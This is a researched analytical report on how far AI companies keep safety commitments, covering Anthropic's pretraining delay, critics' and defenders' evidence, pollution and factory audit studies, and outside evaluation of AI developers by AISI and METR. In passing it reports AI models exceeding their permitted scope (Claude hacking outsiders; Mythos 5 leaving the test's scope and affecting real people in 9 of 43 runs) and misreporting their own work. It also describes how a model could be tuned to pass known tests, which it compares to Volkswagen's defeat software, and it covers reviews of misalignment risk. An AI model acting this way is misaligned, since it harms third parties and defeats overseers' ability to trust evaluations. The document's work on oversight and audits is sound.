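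OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited weeks rather than months. The faults that Jain described would also have annoyed customers, since few businesses want software that misreports its own work. If, to use invented numbers, 80% of committed companies and 40% of opportunistic ones would have shelved such a model, the likelihood ratio is 2, which would raise an outsider's confidence that OpenAI is committed from 50% to 67%. This shift is larger than ten punctual reports would justify, but it leaves a lot of doubt.

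### How costly was Anthropic's six-week delay?

Anthropic disclosed training pauses in September 2026. That month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a listing that raised $81 billion. Eleven days later, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January.

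According to the essay, the delay will last at least six weeks and is meant to improve both the protection of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic may extend it if the company isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the company's existing models stay on sale.

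Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day, a gain of about $70 billion for a company worth around $1 trillion. The share price is a poor measure of what the company sacrificed by delaying. Anthropic's value had fallen by as much as two-fifths in its first days of trading, so a 7% move was not unusual. The price may also have been affected by rumours that weekend, reported by Nolan but not confirmed by Anthropic, of a breakthrough in defeating encryption. At most, the rise shows that investors did not see the delay as a serious blow.

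A rough estimate of the postponed revenue supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's revenue was about $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or nearly $0.9 billion a week. If the next model increased that by 20% (an invented figure), a six-week delay would postpone about $1.1 billion of revenue, or about a thousandth of the company's market value.

Amodei instead measures the loss in time, calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would use up nearly half its lead. The loss is smaller if rivals are slowing down too. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) thought that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about as long that autumn.

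Another commenter there asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a group of models and been about to use its time and computing power for the later stages of their training anyway. A third expected a whistleblower to come forward if the pause was a cover for racing ahead. A fourth thought Amodei would not fake a pause now, because that would sacrifice trust in the company for very little gain, but might do so in the last few months before superintelligence. This is close to Sobel's account of the false adviser, who stays honest until a lie would bring a large enough gain.

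Anthropic's staff transfers may be better evidence than the delay, because a company can end a pause in a day but needs longer to rebuild a team. According to Nolan, the company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, mostly from the teams that build its models, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. However, some of this work also protects the business, because a stolen model would be very valuable to a competitor.

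The essay also proposes a legal limit on how fast companies may use each new model to build the next, with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic says it will try a 14-day version on its own, which is about a sixth to a quarter of the wait it wants the law to impose on everyone. That is consistent with what it has said since February, and it suggests how much unilateral restraint to expect from it. If the work is unfinished in January and Anthropic waits longer while rivals release new models, the extension will be much stronger evidence than the first six weeks.

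### The exchange between Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei

A month before the delay, critics and defenders of Anthropic had set out their evidence unusually fully. The occasion was a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had written and someone had leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces the defence by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said that the draft turned Anthropic's published proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices, and that it left out some things the company wanted. Nathan Calvin responded by asking what kind of company Anthropic really was, and listed nine things it had done in the past year. As Mowshowitz records them, they fall into four groups:

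- Building more capable AI: Anthropic had formed a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion of computing power, spent heavily on speeding up AI research, and let its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI development tasks.
- Weakening its own rules: it had dropped the pause commitment, and had introduced a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on models used inside the company.
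- Misleading or worrying statements: it had told Congress in a letter, which it later walked back, that a misconfiguration rather than "misaligned goals" best explained how Claude came to hack outsiders. It had also commented that "you can't do safety from second place".
- Lobbying: its draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's reading, made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

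According to 新智元, Calvin also argued that if OpenAI had done the same nine things, Anthropic's employees would have called them proof of greed. Swapping the companies' names is a good test, and it should apply to their sacrifices as well as their offences.

Amodei replied by listing nine choices that he thought had helped safety at a high commercial cost and far outweighed Calvin's list. Anthropic had backed SB 53, a California law on AI transparency, when supporting regulation was politically dangerous. It had put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed Mythos, published a set of policy proposals, and stood up to the Department of War. It had also supported limits on chip exports, refused to sell to companies controlled from China, published long risk reports, and contributed 5% in stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei described the investments on Calvin's list as ordinary business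 that predated his call for a slower pace. He defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better.

Self-interest could also explain several of Amodei's examples. Limits on chip exports hold back Chinese competitors, and refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies makes it harder for them to copy Anthropic's models. SB 53 mostly required practices that Anthropic already followed. Long risk reports also help advertise the company to cautious customers. The biological safeguards are less convenient for Anthropic because they sometimes block legitimate scientists. The Mythos delay and the dispute with the Department of War are the hardest to explain by self-interest.

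There is also some evidence that a reputation for caution can hurt a company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that Anthropic's listing documents warned investors of "political backlash" over its views on safety. Lawyers put almost every possible risk into such documents, so the warning deserves only a little weight. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks that other legitimate considerations, some of them not public, forced Anthropic to make several of them. Where that is true, a less committed company would have made the same choice.

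Calvin's list also mixes stronger and weaker evidence. Any company trying to stay at the frontier would buy chips and computing power, so these purchases do little to distinguish a careful company from a careless one, and they broke no promise. They still matter to a forecaster because they raise the cost of stopping later. If Anthropic paid the $500 billion evenly over five years, it would owe about $11.5 billion every six weeks, whether or not it was training anything. It could sell some of that capacity or use it to serve customers, but a long pause would be far more expensive than it would have been in 2023, when Anthropic was a small company making the original promise.

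The letter to Congress is most troubling for anyone who relies on Anthropic to report bad news. The company found the break-ins itself and disclosed them, which counts in its favour, but it then gave lawmakers a more comforting explanation than it later stood by. Walking the letter back was better than defending it. A forecaster should expect Anthropic to disclose serious incidents but be more sceptical of its first account of their causes.

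The two lists don't really contradict each other. Amodei's strategy, which he calls the "race to the top", is to show that careful development can succeed commercially, so that other companies have to copy the practices that attract staff and customers. He writes that this works best for the company in the lead. That company therefore has a reason to give up revenue, customers and even months of sales for safety, but it also has a principled argument against ever falling behind. Amodei's examples mostly concern commercial sacrifices, while Calvin is worried about whether a company would give up its lead.

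### The November statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, staff and the public. The statement concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The signatories included Nobel laureates, safety researchers, and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

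*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the Center's three charges against Anthropic: that it warns of self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its commitments to pause on its own, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The second charge is plainly true. The Center's claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges fits the 2025 change to its security standard much better than the February 2026 change, which the company announced and defended. The lobbying charge is harder to assess because Anthropic has also supported safety laws and, by Amodei's account, asked for a stronger version of SB 53.

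The number and fame of the signatories add little to these facts, since most of them had no inside knowledge. Some also have other interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, has advised it. But the breadth of the coalition does show that people who disagree about almost everything else in AI no longer accept Anthropic's description of itself.

The statement is also consistent with Anthropic being more careful than its competitors. Its introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic "portrays itself as an AI safety company". A forecaster could therefore accept all three charges and still rank Anthropic as the most careful company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That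 could be true even of the most careful company, if it were also the most likely to build a dangerous system first.

Other critics object to the strategy itself. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that the company's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect every rival to be less responsible (Fortune, 2026). Nate Soares, who signed the statement, argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that a company building a technology it thinks might kill everyone, on the grounds that it can't stop the race, has a greater duty to do everything it can to change those circumstances. On this view, Anthropic's policy proposals are part of that duty and should not earn it extra credit.

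Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". Amodei gave a fuller answer in his essay of 30 November. He denied that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and proposed the limit on self-improvement described above. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was not persuaded by the denial. He argues that being at the front of a race leads others to run faster, and that a company can set a good example from second place.

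### Changed minds and broken promises

Defenders of AI companies often say that critics confuse changing one's mind with acting in bad faith. They argue that a company would be foolish to follow a policy it had learned was unworkable, and that calling a company "untrustworthy" means little without saying compared with whom. Critics reply that motives hardly matter to someone deciding whether to rely on the next promise. If Anthropic would reconsider a commitment whenever it became too burdensome, however sincerely, people could rely on its commitments only until that point.

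The critics are right about whether a company will keep a particular promise, but its motives do affect other forecasts. A company that honestly changed its mind will probably announce the next change too, and may tighten its rules when the evidence supports doing so. As an invented example, if half of committed companies and 90% of opportunistic ones would have dropped a unilateral pause commitment by 2026, dropping it has a likelihood ratio of about 0.56. That lowers the probability that the company is committed from 50% to 36%. An outsider who made this update might still be nearly certain that neither kind of company would pause alone for long.

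The direction of the changes is useful evidence of motive. If companies revised their promises only because of new information, some revisions should make the promises more demanding. Google changed its pledge, OpenAI its limit on returns, and Anthropic its pause commitment and security standard, all in ways that helped their businesses. There are also some examples of stricter commitments. Anthropic says it raised its standard for the next model in November, and it has committed to giving outside evaluators the access its employees have. These commitments are recent, and no one knows yet whether Anthropic will keep them when they become inconvenient.

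New promises can also be too vague to test. Amodei writes in his latest essay that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". This may well be sincere, but only the company can say what it believes, and it would have to reach that conclusion when stopping would destroy most of its value.

### What the episodes support

The table applies the same four questions to the main episodes.

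| Episode | Was the commitment specific? | Would keeping it be costly? | What the company did | Did it explain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: computing power for safety research | Partly | Yes | Reportedly fell far short | No figures |
| OpenAI: nonprofit structure | Partly | Yes | Kept formal control, dropped the limit on returns | Yes |
| Google: no AI for weapons | Yes | Yes | Dropped it after nearly seven years | In general terms |
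| Google: reports on new models | Partly | Little | Published one about three weeks late | Partly |
| xAI: limit on dishonesty | Yes | A delayed release | Released a model above the limit | Unclear |
| Anthropic: security against insiders | Yes | Yes | Narrowed it about a week before it applied | Briefly |
| Anthropic: limits on military use | Yes | Yes | Kept them | Yes |
| Anthropic: pausing alone | Mostly | Potentially enormous | Dropped it before it applied | Yes, at length |
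| Anthropic: Mythos held back | No clear prior promise | Yes | Waited about four months | Yes |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | No clear prior promise | Somewhat | Released a successor within weeks | Yes |
| Anthropic: pretraining delayed | No clear prior promise | Hard to tell | Is waiting at least six weeks | Yes |

Of the eight commitments that companies made in advance, only Anthropic's limits on military use clearly survived intact. Companies made the other sacrifices through decisions at the time about a particular model, when they could also choose how much to give up. A forecaster might reasonably expect Anthropic or OpenAI to hold back a model for weeks or a few months when the company's own tests show a serious problem, but has much less reason to expect either company to make a very large sacrifice to keep an old written commitment.

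That conclusion rests on eleven episodes, and it probably makes companies look less reliable than they are, because broken promises get far more news coverage than kept ones. The episodes also differ so much that counting them is only a rough guide. A late report is minor compared with a refusal to obey the Department of War. Anthropic appears most often partly because it has promised more and attracted more scrutiny than Google or xAI. The longest wait in the table is four months, and Anthropic could use the model itself throughout. No company in the table has yet had to choose between keeping a promise and stopping a rival from taking a permanent lead.

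## What outside audits add, and when they fail

Outsiders know about most of these episodes only because a company disclosed them or somebody inside it talked. When outsiders can't see what a company does, a forecaster has to guess from its character and incentives. Independent verification lets the forecaster rely partly on observation instead.

The firm in the earlier example avoids an accident 90% of the time after testing carefully and 60% of the time after skimping. If an outsider is initially 50% confident that the firm tested carefully, an accident-free year raises that confidence to only 60%. A clean report from an auditor who watches the tests, catches 95% of skimping and never accuses a careful firm would raise it to about 95%, even if the outsider has no idea what the firm's managers care about.

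An audit also makes skimping less attractive. The self-interested firm whose reputation was worth 90 would break its word for any gain above 27 if the public had only a 30% chance of noticing. An audit that raised this chance to 90% would raise that threshold to 81, so a firm that could gain 50 by breaking its word would do so without the audit but not with it. A gain of 100 would still be too tempting, but adding a fine of 50 for getting caught would raise the threshold to 126.

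An outside auditor could establish whether a model has reached the danger level that calls for a pause, which companies now mostly judge for themselves, and whether a company that announced a pause has really stopped. But no auditor can inspect a decision that a board has yet to make, such as whether to give up a lead over rivals.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to design an audit comes from industrial pollution in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a certified auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. Auditors could lose certification for filing false reports, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors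 were evidently not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The rest got a package of four changes:

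- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

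Late in the trial, the colleges also checked plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%.

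The trial's figures also give a rough likelihood ratio for an auditor's report. If auditors never reported a violation where there was none, then under the old system they passed about 65% of the readings that were over the limit, compared with about 14% under the new one. A report of compliance therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 under the old system and 7 under the new one. Someone who began 50% confident that a reading was within the limit would move to 61% under the old system and 88% under the new one.

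Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and still found more violations reported at plants under the new rules. Better auditors joining the new system therefore cannot explain the result. The same firm reported more honestly on one set of plants than on another in the same season, so its record under one system would have been a poor guide to its reports under the other.

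Auditors still misreported some readings under the new system. They put 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

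The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest, and they often remained over the limit. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity over 70% of the time when its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was only slightly over. More honest reports changed behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to have serious consequences.

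It is harder to say which of the four changes worked, because the trial had too few plants to test them separately. The best evidence is for the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump under the old system. This comparison was not randomized, so something else that changed at the new year could have contributed. The evidence for the repeat checks is weaker. Auditors at old-system plants became more accurate soon after the colleges checked one of their clients.

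There are no separate estimates of the effects of random assignment and central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checked the work, an auditor could take a higher fee without doing a better job. If plants could still choose their auditors, checks alone would leave auditors wanting a reputation for leniency. A government that copied only one part should not expect an 80% improvement.

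Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that now assigns the auditors, so that neither they nor officials can influence the choice. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

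### Inspections of factories and workplaces

More checking doesn't necessarily help. In a companion experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate of government inspections at some Gujarat plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. They estimate that when the regulator chose which plants to inspect, its inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though it had poor information about the plants.

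Random inspections did more good in US workplaces. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a federal programme that allocated some safety inspections by lottery. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many.

Neither study shows what makes a private auditor thorough. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied this using 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. The factories supplied international brands whose codes of conduct ban such things as child labour and locked fire exits. A chapter of Palmarozzo's *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (2023), written with Short and Toffel, analysed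 similar audits for a global clothing brand that used both its own employees and outside auditing companies. Both of these studies compared audits of the same factory over time.

| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded, Short and colleagues | New violations recorded, Palmarozzo |
|---|---|---|
| Factory or its agent paid, rather than the brand | 8% fewer | – |
| An auditor returned to the same factory | 4% fewer | 30% fewer |
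| A different auditing company took over | – | 29% more |
| The visit was unannounced | No clear difference | 12% more |
| An auditor had taken one more training course | 2% more | – |
| The brand's own staff did the audit | – | 57% more |

Who paid for the audit seems to have had a small effect compared with the results from Gujarat. One reason may be that the brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory had less opportunity to shop for a lenient auditor. Payment probably corrupts auditors most when the payer can also hire and fire them.

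The largest difference in the table is between the brand's own staff and outside companies, which is surprising if independence makes auditors thorough. Palmarozzo distinguishes covering up for the factory from cutting corners to save effort. Formal independence helps prevent cover-ups but can make corner-cutting worse, since nobody is watching the auditor closely. The brand's employees were independent of the factories, and they also worked for a company that wanted to know about problems before journalists found them. The 57% figure comes from closely matched audits, and the gap is about 20% in a broader version of the analysis.

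Both studies count the problems auditors recorded, whereas the Gujarat trial measured actual conditions. An auditor who lists more problems could in principle be fussier rather than better.

### Volkswagen's two kinds of driving

An honest auditor can still get the wrong answer if the test is predictable. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reports that, from 2008, Volkswagen sold about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States that might have contained software for cheating on emissions tests. The software could detect when a car was being tested, and it turned the emissions controls fully on only then. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* states that the cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

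A car with this software passed the official test as reliably as a clean one, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of 1. Testing more cars in the same way would have provided no further evidence. The agency's own laboratory checks had not revealed the problem.

Researchers with no part in the certification exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions in a different way. According to JD Supra, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, noticed discrepancies in European data and commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from cars in use. Two Volkswagen diesels emitted far more than they should have. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, an announcement by California's air regulator, CARB, credits this work with prompting the official investigation. In September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen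 admitted using the software.

The researchers needed only a couple of cars because they measured the behaviour people cared about, under conditions the software did not detect as a test. An AI developer that knew exactly how an evaluator would test its model could likewise prepare the model for those tests without making it safer in use.

### What makes an audit useful

Who selects and pays an auditor matters more than whether the auditor is formally separate from its client. Arthur Andersen and the credit-rating agencies were formally separate from their clients but depended on them for income. Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, which reviews many studies, reports that auditors tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with the client or a chance to sell it other services. Assigning auditors at random and paying them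 from a central pool removes much of this pressure, and rotating them regularly helps with the rest.

Auditors also need access to what they are auditing. In another chapter, Palmarozzo finds that remote audits of companies' management systems record fewer violations than in-person visits, possibly because remote auditors find it harder to gather information. The West Virginia researchers had an unusual advantage because anyone can obtain a Volkswagen. Outsiders who want to examine an AI model before its release need the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it.

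Surprise helps, although the evidence on unannounced factory visits is mixed. A factory that knows when the auditor is coming can unlock its fire exits for the day, but it can't easily rebuild a dangerous staircase. In Gujarat, plants knew the dates of ordinary audits and could have run their filters just for those days. Only the repeat checks were unannounced. Volkswagen's software recognized a test by how it was run, so keeping the date secret would not have helped. An auditor facing a sophisticated firm should therefore vary the method as well as the timing.

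The evidence for publishing results is thinner. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that suppliers improved more when they were at greater risk of public exposure. The Indian state of Maharashtra publishes star ratings for large polluters, and J-PAL reports early signs that a rated plant is more likely to receive a formal legal notice. Publication may therefore work partly by making it harder for a regulator to ignore what it knows.

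Finally, somebody has to act on a bad report. Palmarozzo finds that factories were more likely to fix violations when they sold a larger share of their output to the brand that audited them, and when the brand had more alternative suppliers. A government that depended on a single AI company for its most important systems would have no alternative supplier. Even if a thorough audit found problems, the government could be unable to pressure the company to fix them by threatening to leave.

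### Objections to relying on audits

Audits can be slow. Volkswagen sold its diesels for about seven years before regulators accused it, and an annual inspection of an AI company could describe a model it had already replaced. Continuous measurement partly solves this, and many plants in Gujarat now have sensors that send live readings to the regulator. The expense seems manageable in ordinary industries. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the Gujarat reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, found that inspected employers in California had 9.4% fewer injuries, with no sign of lower sales or employment. The California result may not carry over to AI companies, which are in a race where a delay of a few weeks might decide who leads.

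Companies also worry that auditors will leak secrets, and the risk is real, especially if the auditor sees a model's weights or the weak points in a company's security. Sometimes an auditor can avoid this risk by measuring results from outside. The tests on Volkswagen's exhaust revealed none of its software, so they also could not show why the emissions were so high. An auditor can also publish a verdict and keep the details confidential, but then the public has to take more on trust. None of these studies measured how often leaks happen.

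Good evidence supports the complaint that audits reward box-ticking. Amengual and Distelhorst (2020), in *Cooperation and Punishment*, note that companies may adopt such programmes to placate critics without changing anything in the factories. Short and colleagues recount that in 2012 auditors certified a Pakistani factory against a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows that the standard prohibited. Measuring an outcome, as the Gujarat auditors did with pollution, leaves less room for box-ticking than checking whether a company has a policy. Practical training also helps. The courses that raised the number of recorded violations taught skills such as spotting manipulated payrolls, while auditors with graduate degrees recorded no more violations than others.

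An audit shifts the question of trust from the company to the auditor, which is often much easier to judge. An auditor does similar work hundreds of times, and someone else can repeat a sample of it within days, so its track record is a good predictor of its future work. A company may have to decide whether to give up a decisive lead only once, so it has no comparable record for that decision.

A second auditor adds little if it has the same reasons to be lenient as the first. Suppose each of two auditors would overlook a serious violation 30% of the time. If their reasons are unrelated, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If both overlook it because they want the same client's business, they may both miss it nearly 30% of the time.

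## How AI developers are checked from outside

Government institutes and nonprofit evaluators examine AI companies, but the company usually decides whom to admit and what to show them. No frontier developer yet works under a system like Gujarat's reformed one, in which a regulator assigns the auditor and someone else repeats a sample of the readings. Laws in California and the European Union now protect some employees who speak up and require developers to disclose certain facts. A New York law will add to these duties in January 2027.

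### Testing the model

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests leading models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Its US counterpart signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 to do similar work. Both at first relied on companies' cooperation rather than a legal power to demand access to models.

A test can reveal behaviour that the developer did not expect. In 2026 the British institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test, in ways that affected real people and organizations. The institute published its own account on 4 August. For those 43 runs, at least, someone outside the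 company knew how many incidents there had been, so the share that Anthropic disclosed was not in doubt.

Testing a finished model has limits, as METR (2026) found with the same model in June. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, which were too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on the tests, trends from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. Testing before release also comes too late to prevent harm from internal use.

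### Reviewing the company's own case

Anthropic publishes risk reports explaining why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. An outside reviewer can find errors that ordinary readers would miss, as METR (2026) did in May when it reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field.

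The October review was more important for judging Anthropic's safeguards. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's August report for METR. They agreed on balance that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because Anthropic had trained or guarded them well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

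That last doubt affects how much anyone can learn from the report. If Anthropic's methods would have produced much the same report about a more dangerous model, the report is weak evidence of how dangerous this one is, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Reassurance based on a model's limited capability also stops applying as models improve, and Anthropic releases a new one every few months.

Jurkovic and colleagues read only Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic saw the draft.

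In November METR reviewed the part of the same report on AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, in this case for Anthropic's models as of 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements. Publicly, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Privately, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was probably lower but could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess, but readers could not tell how close to two that guess was.

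Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The timing doesn't prove that METR caused the announcement. METR's publication still matters because Anthropic's remaining promise to delay a model depends partly on whether AI has dramatically sped up AI progress, and without METR, Anthropic would have been the only judge of that.

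### The assessment of research acceleration

METR could check the private figures because it had been working with Anthropic's internal data since the summer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

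Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October, but was very uncertain.

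METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

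Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because a detailed account of how it speeds up research could help its rivals do the same. But the redactions mean that outsiders can't repeat any of METR's work the way the colleges repeated auditors' readings in Gujarat. One remedy would be to let a second evaluator see the same data in confidence. Another, which Mowshowitz (2026) endorses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is for Congress to subpoena the full evidence.

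In early 2026, METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside those companies would start operating without authorization. It published the assessment as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, METR reported weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally.

METR has criticized Anthropic in public, which is some evidence that it is not a lenient auditor, since a reviewer who feared losing access would have been less likely to do so. However, it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk in all three 2026 reviews described here. Nobody has yet seen what METR would publish, or what Anthropic would do, if METR thought a profitable model was too dangerous to keep using.

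### What the laws require

Three laws require AI developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and place most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act sets rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations.

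| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| What companies must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | A safety framework, and reports on new models | A summary of the training data |
| What they must report to officials | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents without undue delay; technical documents on request |
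| Outside audit | Not required, but companies must disclose their use of outside evaluators | Not required | The European Commission can evaluate a model itself |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

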